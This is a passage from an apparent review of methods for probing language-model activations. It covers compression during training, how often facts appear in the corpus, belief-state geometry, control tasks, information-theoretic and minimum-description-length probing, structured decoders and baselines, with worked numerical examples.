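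Small changes to the source change the result. If the last sentence of each text depended on the founder, an ideal Z would have to keep both bits from the beginning. If instead the founder still had no effect on the later text, but queens had founded 80% of coastal towns and kings 80% of inland towns, a probe for the founder would score 80% by reading the location.

### Compression during the training of OLMo 2

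Tishby and Zaslavsky predicted in 2015 that neural networks approach this ideal in two phases, first gaining information about the output and then losing irrelevant information about the input. Conklin and colleagues tested the prediction on the OLMo 2 models, whose developers published copies saved at many points during training.

Measuring the information in lists of thousands of numbers is difficult, so the researchers used an approximation. They scaled every activation to the same length, so that only its direction mattered, and compared it with 100 random directions. Each activation counted towards all 100, with more weight on the directions closest to its own. The resulting distribution measures how widely the activations scatter. They then repeated the calculation for activations that shared the same current token. If the activations for a token such as *Oslo* scatter much less than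 activations in general, activations carry a lot of information about the current token. Grouping activations by the tokens that follow measures how much information they carry about those tokens. The estimates come from 10,000 samples of C4, a large collection of web text.

In the seven-billion-parameter model, information about the following text rose quickly at first. Information about the input then fell slowly for most of the training, and the ratio of the two moved towards 1, where every bit kept about the past is also a bit about the future. This second phase began roughly when the prediction error started to level off. The 32-billion-parameter model followed the same pattern. The one-billion-parameter model completed the first phase but then oscillated and drifted away from that ideal.

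Conklin and colleagues conclude that models below seven billion parameters have difficulty compressing. But they found the opposite pattern in the Pythia family, where the 1.4-billion-parameter model expanded and then compressed, while the 6.9-billion-parameter model was still expanding late in training. Pythia models were trained on only about 7.5% as many tokens as the small OLMo 2 model, and the researchers suggest that the larger Pythia model was undertrained. The amount of training text relative to model size may therefore matter more than size alone.

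Across 47 open models, the ratio of future to past information had a correlation of 0.52 with performance on six benchmarks, which suggests that the measure captures something useful. However, the researchers say they estimated entropy for a particular sample, not the true entropy of the activations. They also cut the context to between one and four tokens because longer sequences rarely repeat, so the measurement excludes a fact from a sentence 200 tokens earlier. Since they could not compute the exact ideal for a full vocabulary, they used a simpler upper limit, that Z cannot hold more information about the future than about the past.

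The measure is also too coarse to predict the result of a particular probe. A distribution over 100 directions can carry at most 6.6 bits per layer, whereas a probe can weight thousands of numbers separately. If differences in latitude change the activations only slightly, latitude could be absent from the estimate but still readable by a linear probe.

Researchers disagreed about the second phase before anybody looked for it in language models. Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby reported it in small networks in 2017. Saxe and colleagues then found that it can depend on the type of non-linear function in the network, and Goldfeld and colleagues found that networks do not necessarily need compression to generalise. Compression is hard to measure partly because a network without random noise usually gives different inputs different activations, even if the differences are tiny. Such a network may strictly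 lose no information, and how much compression researchers find depends on how finely they divide the space of activations. The results for OLMo 2 extend the two-phase pattern to some large language models, but they don't settle this dispute.

### How often the text mentions a fact

The effect of the corpus on the weights is easier to test, because researchers can count what the corpus contains. Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, studied 25 kinds of factual relation, such as a country and its largest city or a company and its chief executive. They searched about two trillion tokens of training text for about 10,000 names and counted how often the two members of each pair appeared in the same training sequence.

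For each relation, they also looked for a linear map from the activation of the subject, such as *Miles Davis*, to the later activation from which the model predicts the object, *trumpet*. They derived this map from the model's own computation, by measuring for eight examples how small changes in the first activation affect the second, rather than fitting it as a probe. They then used the map to edit the activation of *Miles Davis* to try to make the model predict *guitar*, and recorded how often such edits worked.

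The success rate of the edits had a correlation of 0.82 with the average number of co-occurrences, compared with 0.66 for how often the subject appeared overall and 0.59 for the object. On average, more than 90% of the edits worked once the pairs in a relation had co-occurred about 1,000 times for OLMo-7B, 2,000 times for GPT-J (six billion parameters), and 4,000 times for OLMo-1B. It made little difference whether a model reached the threshold early or late in training. The smallest model needed the most co-occurrences, but three models provide only weak evidence about the effect of size.

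A model can also produce a fact for which no such map exists. Stars and their constellations appeared together only about 21 times on average, and only 44% of the edits worked. OLMo-7B still named the right constellation 84% of the time when the prompt included a few examples.

Given these results, a probe's score on a mixed list of places or people probably depends in part on how often people have written about each item, although Merullo and colleagues did not test this. Suppose that a probe predicts latitude with an R² of 0.90 for famous cities and 0.30 for obscure ones, and that latitude has the same mean and variance in both groups. If half the cities on the list are famous, R² for the whole list is 0.60. With the same model and probe, it would be 0.84 if 90% were famous and 0.36 if 90% were obscure. The inference from Merullo and colleagues' results is uncertain because their counts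 are averages for whole relations, not counts for single items. One could check it by reporting a probe's errors separately for frequent and rare names.

### Facts that a name does not bring up

Repeating a fact in training is not enough for a model to answer questions about it if the wording never changes. Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, invented 100,000 people and wrote a six-sentence biography of each, giving a birth date, birthplace, university, field of study, employer and place of work. They trained models from scratch on these biographies, then trained them further on questions about half the people and tested them on questions about the other half.

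When each person had a single biography, the models learned to reproduce it almost perfectly but answered only 9.7% of the test questions correctly. Most of the correct answers were birth dates, which always came directly after the name. With five biographies per person, each with different wording and sentence order, accuracy rose to 96.6%. Larger models and more training did not solve the problem, and some models still could not answer the questions after being trained on every person's biography 1,350 times.

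Allen-Zhu and Li used probes to find out why. Their probes were almost linear, with a small adjustment to the model's input layer. For models trained on single biographies, a probe for the employer was right about 2% of the time when it read the activation soon after the person's name, against a baseline of 1.5%. When it read the activation just before the employer's name, it was right almost every time. The model had apparently learned to predict the employer from the whole preceding passage, including the birth date and the university, rather than from the person's name alone. For models trained on five varied biographies, the probes were almost perfect immediately after the person's name.

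Both models stored the employers in their weights, but a researcher who probed only the name would have found them in one model and missed them in the other. Studies of places and dates usually probe the activation at the end of a name, so they could miss stored facts in the same way. The frequency thresholds are also harder to interpret, because a pair that co-occurs 1,000 times in ordinary text does so in many different sentences, and the counts of Merullo and colleagues therefore partly measure variety. *Knowledge Acquisition During Pre-training?* (2026) notes, however, that another experiment from 2024 reached a different conclusion about the benefits of rewording.

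In Allen-Zhu and Li's experiments, including varied biographies of some people also made it easier to retrieve facts about people who had only one biography. Famous cities might similarly help a model arrange what it has learned about obscure ones, but Allen-Zhu and Li did not vary how often real places appeared.

### Tracking a hidden cause

The facts discussed so far are fixed, but a model also compresses its current input. Researchers have studied this using artificial sources whose hidden states they know exactly. *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (Shai, Marzen and colleagues, 2024) describes a source that endlessly repeats the sequence 0, 1, random digit. Its hidden state is its place in this cycle. A reader who joins at an unknown point can work out the probability of each place from the digits seen so far. The paper calls these probabilities a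 belief state.

Suppose the reader sees 0 and then 1. Only one place in the cycle fits, and the next digit must be the random one. If the reader sees 1 and then 0, two places fit equally well. In both cases the next digit is equally likely to be 0 or 1, but the digit after that is certain to be 0 in the first case and has a one in four chance of being 0 in the second. A predictor that treats the two cases alike will predict the next digit just as well, but it will do worse on the one after. The founder of the town could be dropped without this loss because it never mattered later.

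Shai and colleagues trained small transformers, the type of network behind most language models, on the output of such sources. For one source with three hidden states, the possible belief states form a fractal when plotted in a triangle. A linear regression from the transformer's final activations, which have 64 numbers, reproduced the fractal. The regression's error fell as the transformer trained, and it still worked when the researchers fitted it on only 20% of the inputs. When they assigned the belief states to the wrong inputs, the fractal collapsed to a point.

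Another source produced two random digits followed by a third that depended on whether the first two were equal. It had 36 belief states, many of which gave the same prediction for the next digit, but the transformer still represented these states differently. Distances between its representations matched the true distances between belief states (R² = 0.95) much better than they matched differences in next-digit prediction (R² = 0.31). Regression recovered the full pattern only from the activations of all layers together, so a probe that reads one layer could miss information that the model keeps.

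This is strong evidence that next-token training can lead a network to track hidden causes. *Constrained belief updates explain geometric structures in transformer representations* (2025) reports that later work has found the same pattern in recurrent networks, which process text differently. But the sources had at most five hidden states and three tokens. Shai and colleagues expect that belief states for natural language would need more numbers than an activation has, so a model could keep them only in compressed form.

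*Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (Jerpelea, 2026) used text closer to ordinary language. Google's Gemma 2 2B generated 400,000 short documents while Jerpelea pushed its activations in one of eight directions. The active direction was the hidden state, which lasted about 20 tokens on average before changing to one of its two neighbours on a ring. Jerpelea then trained a smaller model on the text alone. A linear probe of the smaller model's activations predicted the belief state with an R² of 0.49 and identified the correct direction 57.7% of the time, compared with 12.5% for a random guess.

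An ideal observer with full access to Gemma and the ring's rules would have named the right direction only 76.2% of the time, because the text does not always reveal it, so part of the gap to 100% is not the model's failure. Jerpelea also tested a second model on the ring documents. It had trained on text in which the direction could jump to any of the other seven, so it had no ring to learn, yet it reached an R² of 0.41. Most of the first model's score therefore came from recognising the kind of text each direction produces, and learning the order of the states added perhaps 0.08.

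The question is still open for ordinary text. *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) searched pretrained models for similar structures and found one candidate that both prediction and intervention supported. *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) found readable estimates of quantities such as an average when models read series of numbers, but did not extend this result to other kinds of text.

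### Consistent errors

The hidden cause of a text is whatever led its writer to write it, and writers can be wrong. In *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, Krestnikov (2026) trained models on mathematical problems that each appeared twice, once with a correct solution and once with a false one. A model that only reproduced these frequencies would assign as much probability to the correct solution as to all possible false ones combined.

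When the errors were random, a model with 86 million parameters gave the correct solution 59% of the time. When all the false solutions followed one consistent wrong rule, it did so 48.8% of the time, and the small shortfall from 50% almost disappeared once Krestnikov compared solutions of equal length. Models with 418 million to three billion parameters showed the same contrast, with 55 to 57% for random errors and about 50% for consistent ones. Smaller models in the main experiment showed no preference for the truth.

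The better-supported explanation for this is that it matters whether a model can predict the error. Compression is also a plausible explanation, since a consistent rule takes less capacity to store than random errors, but Krestnikov tested it and could not confirm it. If storage size were decisive, models should favour the truth more strongly over a false rule with more constants to memorise, but the correct solution received 55.6% with one constant and 51.3% with 64. The single-constant result also shows that models favour the truth over some consistent false rules, for reasons that remain unclear.

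Krestnikov also replaced names throughout a set of Wikipedia paragraphs, changing every *France* to *Japan* and every *Paris* to *Tokyo*. Models trained on an equal mix of true and altered paragraphs did not assign higher probability to the true ones. If most writers placed a city in the wrong country and described it as if it were there, a probe would probably recover the wrong country.

### Causes or coarse labels

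Some argue that pressure to compress should lead a model to the causes behind a text. Shai and colleagues quote Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, who said that predicting the next token well "means that you understand the underlying reality" that produced it. This is plausible for city locations. A thousand cities form 499,500 pairs, and how often two cities appear together depends partly on the distance between them. A model could store 2,000 coordinates and derive the distances instead of storing something about each pair. The experiments with belief states support the argument, because a transformer that saw only tokens learned to represent the process that had generated them.

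The opposing argument is that coarse labels are enough for a model to predict text well. Texts about Oslo mention Norwegian, kroner and snow, and a label for the country predicts most of this. The exact latitude adds little, since few sentences would read differently if the city lay 50 kilometres further north. The low-rank word vectors described earlier likewise keep broad patterns and lose fine ones.

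Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers learn factored representations*, offer some support for this from training. They built a token source from five hidden processes. Tracking every combination of the processes' states takes 242 numbers, but tracking each process separately takes only ten, which is enough if the processes are independent given the tokens. The researchers then replaced some of the tokens with random ones, which made the processes dependent given the tokens, so the ten numbers lost some information. The transformers still learned the ten-number version within a few hundred training steps, and only later expanded it to recover the missing detail. This simplification concerned links between processes rather than regions on a map, so the result supports the argument by analogy.

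The two arguments imply different probe results. If a model has learned coordinates, a probe should order towns correctly within one country, including towns that texts rarely mention together, and it should become more precise as models improve. If the model has learned only labels, such as country and century, the probe should put most towns near the middle of their country and most people near the middle of their century. Its R² could still be high, because countries and centuries lie far apart. In a story about beakers, a probe should recover the current contents of each beaker if the first argument is right, and something simpler, such as whether anybody has poured from it, if the second is right.

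A model may also do both. By the Oslo calculation, each further bit of precision is worth storing only if it shortens the code for enough sentences. Even small savings add up for a capital that appears in millions of texts, while for a village that appears in three, only the country may be worth storing. A probe would then find fine positions for famous places and coarse ones for the rest. Krestnikov's negative result is a reason for caution, since it shows that a simple account of storage requirements does not always predict what happens in training.

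### Information that prediction does not need

Real activations often keep information that is useless for prediction, which an ideal compressor would drop. Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues (2026) showed this in *What do your logits know?* with three models that process images and text. They gave the models pictures of simple objects and asked for one-word answers to questions such as whether there was a blue sphere. Linear probes of the activations recovered the sphere's material and size, the colours of other objects and the number of objects in the background, none of which was needed for the answer. Most of these probes were close to perfect.

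One reason a language model keeps information it doesn't need for the next token is that layers add to an activation instead of replacing it, so information stays unless some layer cancels it. Fedzechkina and colleagues also point out that a general-purpose model has no fixed target. The next question might be about the background, and a model that had dropped it could not answer. During training, later tokens draw on the activations of earlier ones through attention, so each activation is also shaped by prediction errors later in the passage and may keep information that only becomes useful a page later.

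Because a transformer can attend to earlier tokens, it does not have to compute a beaker's contents as soon as the text describes a pour. It could compute them later, when they are needed to predict the next token. A probe that reads the activation straight after the pour might then fail, even though the model would answer a question about the beaker correctly.

Most of the unneeded information in the picture experiment disappeared only at the end. The final scores for *Yes* and *No* mainly reflected things that affected the answer, such as blur or other noise in the image. When the researchers looked at the scores of more tokens, they could again recover details such as the sphere's material.

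Some information may survive because nothing in training removes it. In the example of the towns, *king* and *queen* start training with different random lists of numbers. Later text never depends on the founder, so the training loss doesn't push the two lists together or apart. A probe for the founder could therefore score 100% on a real network, although it would score only 50% on the ideal compressor.

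## How much of a score comes from the probe instead of the model

A city's name determines its location, unless several places share the name, so a language model's activations cannot contain more information about the city's latitude than the name does.

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, turned this point into a proof. Let S be a text, R(S) the model's activations for it, and T the fact that a probe looks for. A theorem called the data-processing inequality states that no calculation on S can increase its mutual information with T:

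I(T; S) ≥ I(T; R(S))

If different texts always produce different activations, as they usually do in a network without random noise, somebody could in principle work backwards from the activations to the text. The theorem then also applies in the other direction:

I(T; R(S)) ≥ I(T; S)

The two quantities must therefore be equal. The proof doesn't depend on training, so it also covers a network with random weights. Pimentel and colleagues conclude that a perfect probe would teach researchers about language but nothing about the model.

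The name and the activation differ in how easily a city's latitude can be extracted from them. A formula that starts from the letters of a name like *Lagos* needs a separate entry for each city, while one that starts from the activation may need only a few thousand weights, fitted on other cities. Pimentel and colleagues call this "ease of extraction" and urged researchers to define it rigorously.

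### Usable information

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, define information relative to what a reader is able to do with it. An encrypted message contains as much information about an enemy's plans as the decrypted one, but a reader who cannot break the code learns nothing from it. Let V be the set of formulas the reader may use. The uncertainty that remains about Y once the reader has X is

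H_V(Y|X) = the smallest average of −log₂ f[X](Y) that any formula f in V achieves

where f[X](Y) is the probability that the formula gives to the true answer. Usable information is the reduction in uncertainty:

I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y|X)

Here H_V(Y) is the uncertainty for a reader who predicts Y without seeing X. If V contains every possible formula, usable information equals mutual information. If V contains only linear probes, usable information measures how much information about Y a linear probe can extract from X.

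Suppose an activation has two numbers. The first, h₁, is 1 for a northern city and −1 for a southern one. The second, h₂, is 1 for July and −1 for January. The probe has to classify the season as summer or winter.

| City and month | h₁ | h₂ | h₁ × h₂ | Season |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oslo, July | 1 | 1 | 1 | Summer |
| Oslo, January | 1 | −1 | −1 | Winter |
| Sydney, July | −1 | 1 | −1 | Winter |
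| Sydney, January | −1 | −1 | 1 | Summer |

If the four cases are equally common, h₁ and h₂ together determine the season, so their mutual information with it is one bit. But neither number helps on its own, and the best linear probe gives summer a probability of 1/2 every time, so the usable information is zero. If a later layer adds the product h₁ × h₂, a linear probe can get every season right, and the usable information rises to one bit. A more powerful probe that can multiply would also score 100% on the earlier layer, but the probe would be doing the multiplication instead of the model.

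Xu and colleagues prove that for linear probes with normally distributed errors of fixed variance, usable information equals R² times the variance of the fact, up to the choice of units. In the four-city example, always guessing the average latitude gave a mean squared error of 558, and the probe without a penalty reduced this to 36. The reduction of 522 is 94% of 558, so R² is 0.94.

These definitions assume that the reader has found the best formula in V, which may take more labelled examples than a researcher has. When Pimentel and colleagues tested BERT, an early language model from Google, its activations seemed to contain less information about parts of speech than static word vectors did in six of eleven languages. Their own theorem rules this out, and they attribute the result to limited data. *A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing* (Pimentel and Cotterell, 2021)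 therefore measures information for a learner with a limited number of examples. For such a learner, processing a text can add information. With very few examples, the learner overfitted to BERT's long lists of numbers, which made its predictions worse. Pimentel and Cotterell recommend plotting information against the number of examples instead of reporting a single value.

### Control tasks

A probe can also succeed by memorising. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) measured how much a probe can memorise. In their real task, the probe labelled each word in a sentence with one of 45 part-of-speech categories. For the control task, they drew a random category for each distinct word and used it for every occurrence of that word, so *dog* might be labelled an adverb throughout. Since these categories are arbitrary, the language model's training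 could not have arranged the activations to fit them, and the probe has to recognise each word and memorise its category. Most words in the test sentences also occur in the probe's training sentences, so memorising raises the probe's score on held-out sentences too.

Hewitt and Liang call the difference between the two accuracies selectivity. They used activations from the first layer of ELMo, a language model from 2018:

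| Probe | Parts of speech | Random categories | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Linear, restricted to 10 dimensions | 97.0% | 64.0% | 33.0 |
| Network with a hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Network with a hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The four probes did almost equally well on the real task but differed greatly in how well they memorised. Even the ordinary linear probe learned 71% of the random categories. Alain and Bengio had compared probes to thermometers, but Hewitt and Liang prefer to compare them to craftspeople, whose results depend on their skill as well as their materials.

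Selectivity can also change a comparison between layers. A linear probe was slightly less accurate on ELMo's second layer (96.6%) than on its first, but more selective (31.4 against 26.0). On an untrained network on top of ELMo's word vectors, a linear probe reached 96.3% accuracy, but its selectivity was only 20.6. Accuracy therefore barely distinguishes the second layer from random weights, while the selectivity scores suggest that a probe on the second layer relies less on recognising individual words.

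Pimentel and colleagues object that knowing a language involves a great deal of memorising, so it is odd to prefer probes that memorise badly. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports conflicting results for a method that prompts the language model instead of training a separate classifier. The method scored 74.48% on random categories, although another test in the study had suggested that it learns little by itself. A score on random categories also depends both on the probe and on how easily a word can be identified from its activations.

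Control tasks need to be adapted for facts about places. Each city usually appears only once in a list, so if every city gets its own random number, no probe can predict the numbers of held-out cities, and every probe will score about zero or lower on the control. A more useful control would give all cities in a country the same random number. A probe that predicts these numbers for held-out cities must be using information about the country, and it might predict latitude the same way.

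Belinkov notes that it is less clear how to design control tasks for properties of whole sentences. Recent studies have found some ways to do so. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict whether copying an activation from a chain of reasoning into another run will succeed. Copying succeeds more often for early steps than for late ones, so a probe could score above chance from a step's position alone. One control gives all activations at the same step the same random label, and another shuffles the real labels within each step. The probes' AUC exceeded that of the shuffled control by an average of 0.28 for one model and 0.26 for another, so the probes used information beyond a step's position.

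### More weights than examples

A linear probe on an activation of 4,096 numbers has 4,096 weights. Fitting it perfectly to 2,000 cities means solving 2,000 equations with more than twice as many unknowns. This is possible for any labels, provided that no city's activation is a weighted sum of the others. Let H be a table with one row of activation values per city, and let y be the list of labels. The weights

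w = Hᵀ(HHᵀ)⁻¹y

then satisfy Hw = y exactly, whether y contains latitudes, shuffled latitudes or the cities' telephone numbers. A perfect score on the fitted cities is therefore no evidence of anything.

Testing on held-out cities can expose a probe that fits its training cities perfectly even though the activations contain no information about the labels. Suppose the activations are independent, normally distributed random numbers unrelated to the labels, and the probe is fitted without a penalty. With n training cities and d weights, the expected R² on new cities is about −n / (d − n − 1). For 2,000 cities and 4,096 weights, this is −0.95, although R² on the training cities is 1. A ridge penalty would bring the held-out score closer to zero but could not make the labels predictable.

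A probe can also miss information when activations are long and training examples are scarce. *Before the Choice* (2026) used activations of 5,376 numbers and up to a few thousand artificial situations. As the number of training situations grew from about 218 to 421 and then 852, the probe's score on a control rose from 0.394 to 0.621 and then 0.752. A researcher with only the smallest set could easily have concluded that the activations contained little information.

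A probe can score higher on one representation than on another simply because the first is longer. A probe on a static word vector may have 300 weights, while a probe on an activation has thousands, and the extra numbers can help even if the network that produces them is untrained. Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026), in *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, chose random points in a square, turned each point's two coordinates into 256 numbers with fixed random formulas, and fed these into an untrained network. Once the network was about 100 units wide, a linear probe on its output recovered the coordinates with an R² close to 1. This is possible because a weighted sum of enough random curves can approximate almost any smooth function.

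This argument applies only if the fact varies smoothly with the input. A city's latitude doesn't vary smoothly with the letters of its name, so a wide random network should not be able to place cities that the probe has never seen. The risk is greater for facts that follow from the text, such as the contents of a beaker. In either case, the fairest comparison uses the same examples and the same number of dimensions for the trained model and the random network. Random compression can equalise the dimensions. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026), for example, also runs its probes on activations randomly compressed to 64 numbers.

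### Counting the cost of a probe

Selectivity depends on the size and settings of the probe. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, instead measure how much effort a probe needs to reach its accuracy. They imagine that Alice and Bob both have the activations, but only Alice has the labels, which she wants to send to Bob in as few bits as possible. She sends the first t₁ labels without any help from a probe. Both then fit the same probe to those labels and use its predictions to shorten the code for the next block. They refit the probe after every block, and the total length is

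L = t₁ log₂ K − Σ log₂ p(next block | probe fitted to all earlier blocks)

where K is the number of categories. If the activations make the labels easy to learn, the predictions soon become good and the later blocks are cheap.

Suppose Alice sends the hemispheres of 16 cities. The table compares two invented sets of activations, one in which the hemisphere is easy to find and one in which it is hard:

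| Labels | Easy to find | Hard to find |
|---|---|---|
| First 4 | 4 × 1 = 4 bits | 4 × 1 = 4 bits |
| Next 4 | 4 × 0.5 = 2 bits | 4 × 1 = 4 bits |
| Last 8 | 8 × 0.25 = 2 bits | 8 × 0.5 = 4 bits |
| Total | 8 bits | 12 bits |

If encoding a label takes half a bit, the probe gives the correct hemisphere a probability of 0.71, and a quarter of a bit means 0.84. With many more examples, both probes might reach the same accuracy, but the difference in code length would still show which activations made the task easier.

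Alice could instead send the probe's weights first and then use the probe to encode all the labels:

L = bits for the weights + bits for the labels given the weights

Weights that must be exact take more bits to describe than weights that can be approximate, so a complicated probe takes more bits to describe than a simple one. Voita and Titov found that the two methods they tested, variational coding and online coding, agreed closely.

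They applied both methods to Hewitt and Liang's tasks. At ELMo's input layer, a probe with two hidden layers scored 93.7% on parts of speech and 96.3% on random categories, so the random categories seemed easier to read. But under the method that sends the weights, the code took 267,000 bits for the random categories and 163,000 for parts of speech. When the researchers repeated the test with ten probe settings, the random categories had higher accuracy in eight but never had the shorter code.

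Both methods count only what the probe learns. They don't count a rule that a researcher builds into the probe, however much it contributes to the score, because Alice and Bob know the rule in advance.

### A decoder that follows the story by itself

*Structured Decoding of World States from Language Model Representations* (Liu, 2026) shows how much such a rule can do. It uses bAbI, a collection of artificial stories in which people walk between rooms, pick things up and put them down. If Mary picks up the football in the kitchen and goes to the garden, the football is in the garden too, although the sentence about her walk doesn't mention it. For each sentence, Liu's simulator recorded where four people were, who held each of three objects, and where each object was.

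The language model was Qwen2.5-7B, an open model from Alibaba. Liu took activations from a middle layer at the end of each sentence, fitted the probes on 2,800 stories and tested them on 1,200 others. A linear probe trained to name the location of each object was right 42.0% of the time and never got a whole story right. Guessing uniformly among the six rooms and an "unknown" category would score 14%. Always giving the most common answer would be a stronger baseline, but Liu doesn't report how often that answer occurs.

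Liu's structured decoder works in three steps. A small neural network reads the activation for each sentence and scores where each person might be and who might hold each object. A second component, a conditional random field, scores the possible changes from one sentence to the next and picks the most plausible sequence for the whole story. Its scores depend on the current activation, so it can keep Mary in the kitchen until a sentence reports that she has left. Finally, a rule that Liu wrote by hand works out where the objects are:

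object's location = its holder's location, if somebody holds it

object's location = its previous location, if nobody does

Liu trained this decoder with labels for people and holders, and used the labels for object locations only to evaluate it. The results show how the score depends on the parts of the decoder:

| Decoder | Object locations right | Whole stories right |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, predicting objects directly | 42.0% | 0.0% |
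| Small network and event-dependent changes, predicting objects directly | 51.5% | 1.7% |
| Small network and hand-written rule | 46.2% | 0.1% |
| The same, plus a fixed tendency for things to stay put | 67.4% | 3.5% |
| The same, with event-dependent changes | 98.1% | 82.8% |

Liu then gave the full decoder only the input embeddings of the current sentence. These are the fixed lists of numbers that a model looks up for its tokens before the first layer, so they contain nothing about earlier sentences. The decoder still scored 98.5%. It only needed to detect from each sentence that Mary had moved or picked something up, and could carry that information from one sentence to the next itself. Its 98.1% score on the activations is therefore no evidence that Qwen keeps track of the football.

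Liu's other results fit this explanation. Activations from a version of Qwen with half a billion parameters gave 98.0%, almost the same as the larger model's. A version of the decoder that used only the sentences so far reached 97.3%, so the decoder didn't depend on looking ahead in the story.

The experiment also doesn't show that Qwen fails to track objects, because the model might store an object's location at a different token or in a form that a linear probe cannot read. Liu warns against attributing the rise from 42.0% to 98.1% to a single cause, since the two decoders differ in their labels, their size (about 80,000 fitted numbers versus 3.8 million) and the hand-written rule. Liu reports the input-embedding test only for the structured decoder. Running it with the linear probe would show how much of the 42.0% depends on earlier sentences.

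Random labels would probably not have revealed the problem. If Liu had shuffled the locations among the stories, the decoder would have found no pattern that carried over to new stories, and its low control score would have made it look very selective. Shuffled labels can show that a probe memorises, but to find out whether it computes the answer itself, a researcher has to give the same probe the model's input.

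### Simple or powerful probes

Pimentel and colleagues argue for using the most accurate probe available. Any probe gives a lower bound on the information in the activations:

I(T; R) ≥ H(T) − (the probe's average loss in bits)

A better probe has a smaller loss, so its bound is closer to the true value than a weaker probe's.

A linear probe can miss information that a more powerful probe recovers. In *Reasoning Theater* (2026), a linear probe predicted the final answers of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 to exam questions with 31.85% accuracy. A probe that used attention to combine the activations of many tokens reached 87.98%, but only 28.24% when the researchers trained it on random labels. This control makes memorisation unlikely, but the probe could still have inferred the answer from the reasoning that the model had already written. A test with input embeddings could check this.

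A linear probe can also fail because the researcher chose the wrong labels, as with black and white pieces in Othello. *Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models* (2026) describes a similar case with Sudoku. Linear probes for the contents of single cells were imperfect in every layer, while probes for the state of larger units of the puzzle were almost perfect from the fourth layer on.

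The argument for simple probes is that a powerful probe may compute a fact that the model has not computed, as the season example and Liu's decoder illustrate. Hewitt and Liang also found that their probe with a hidden layer often mistook *Systems*, in the company name *Environmental Systems Co.*, for a plural proper noun. They suspect that the probe created this category itself by combining two separate clues, that the word is a name and that it looks plural. Their linear probe made this mistake much less often. Pimentel and colleagues interpret the same errors as a reason to use an even better probe.

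The two sides are partly answering different questions. A powerful probe gives a better estimate of how much information is present, but activations that identify a city already contain enough information to determine its latitude. A simple probe that succeeds is better evidence of what the model has computed, because the probe can do less of the computation itself. If a simple probe fails, the fact may still be present in another form. *Conditional probing* (Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues, 2021) treats the choice of probe as a hypothesis about how a model encodes a fact. On this view, a linear probe tests whether a weighted sum of the activations is enough to recover the fact.

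The field has not settled on one answer, so *Model Internals Speak Volumes* reports results for both a linear probe and a small neural network. Given the same activations, the linear probe scored 0.80 and the neural network 0.86 at predicting a language model's next move in a maze-like grid. This difference matters much less than the one between Liu's decoders.

### The baselines a result needs

*Excess Separability* (2026) sums up the consensus as the view that a probe's accuracy has meaning only in relation to a stated control. For facts about the world, four baselines are especially useful, and each rules out a different explanation:

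| Baseline | What a clearly higher score on the trained model rules out |
|---|---|
| Untrained model | The network's structure and random weights are enough |
| Input embeddings | The separate tokens are enough, with the probe doing the rest |
| Static word vectors | Simple co-occurrence statistics, in the form of one vector per word, are enough |
| Arbitrary labels | The probe's ability to memorise is enough |

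An untrained model can be a strong baseline. When Voita and Titov randomized all of ELMo's weights above the input layer, the probe's accuracy at identifying parts of speech fell only from 97.8% to 95.7%. The benefit of training was clearer in the length of the code needed to transmit the labels, which grew from 209,000 to 273,000 bits. Because they kept the trained input layer, their test measures what training the later layers contributed. Measuring the effect of training as a whole would require randomizing the input embeddings too.

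Input embeddings are also learned during training, so if *Paris* is a single token, its embedding may already contain some geography. If a probe does equally well on embeddings and on later activations, that would show that the later layers made the location no easier to read, but the model may still have learned something about it. For stories, embeddings are a stricter test, since the embedding of *football* is the same wherever the football is. The baseline has to use the same decoder as the main experiment, as Liu's did, to show what the decoder contributes.

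Static word vectors are the closest baseline for testing whether a language model contains more than word statistics, because they are also learned from a large body of text. If a probe scores higher on the model's activations than on these vectors, the activations make some information easier for the probe to read. That advantage could still come from more training text or better handling of names with several words, rather than from a map in the model.

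Subtracting a baseline's score from the model's can be misleading if the two contain different parts of the same fact. Hewitt and colleagues give the example of a representation that encodes the part of speech only for ambiguous words. It would score below a baseline that knows each word's usual category, although it contains exactly what the baseline lacks. Their alternative is to fit one probe to the baseline alone and another to the baseline and the activation together:

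gain = score(baseline and activation) − score(baseline)

For broad parts of speech in ELMo, simple subtraction put the first layer 0.20 bits above the input embeddings and the second layer 0.16 bits above them. With the combined probes, the gains were 0.22 and 0.20 bits, so about half of the apparent decline between the layers concerned information that the input embeddings already provided. For cities, the same method would compare a probe on word vectors alone with a probe on word vectors and activations together. The gain would measure what the activations add about location.

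## What a middling score can mean

Very different models can get the same score, even one well above every baseline. R² is computed from the sum of squared errors over all cities, so one large error can lower it as much as many small ones.

### Three probes with an R² of 0.5

Suppose a researcher fits a latitude probe to each of three language models and tests it on eight invented towns, four in a northern region and four in a southern one. The probes make these predictions:

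| Town | True latitude | Half exact | Equal noise | Region only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| North 1 | 64 | 40 | 54 | 50 |
| North 2 | 52 | 52 | 62 | 50 |
| North 3 | 48 | 48 | 38 | 50 |
| North 4 | 36 | 40 | 46 | 50 |
| South 1 | 44 | 44 | 34 | 30 |
| South 2 | 32 | 40 | 42 | 30 |
| South 3 | 28 | 40 | 18 | 30 |
| South 4 | 16 | 16 | 26 | 30 |

The half-exact probe gets four towns right and gives the overall average, 40, for the others. The equal-noise probe is ten degrees off for every town. The region-only probe gives each town the average latitude of its region. The squared errors add up to 800 in all three columns. The squared distances of the true latitudes from their average add up to 1,600, so R² is 0.5 for each probe.

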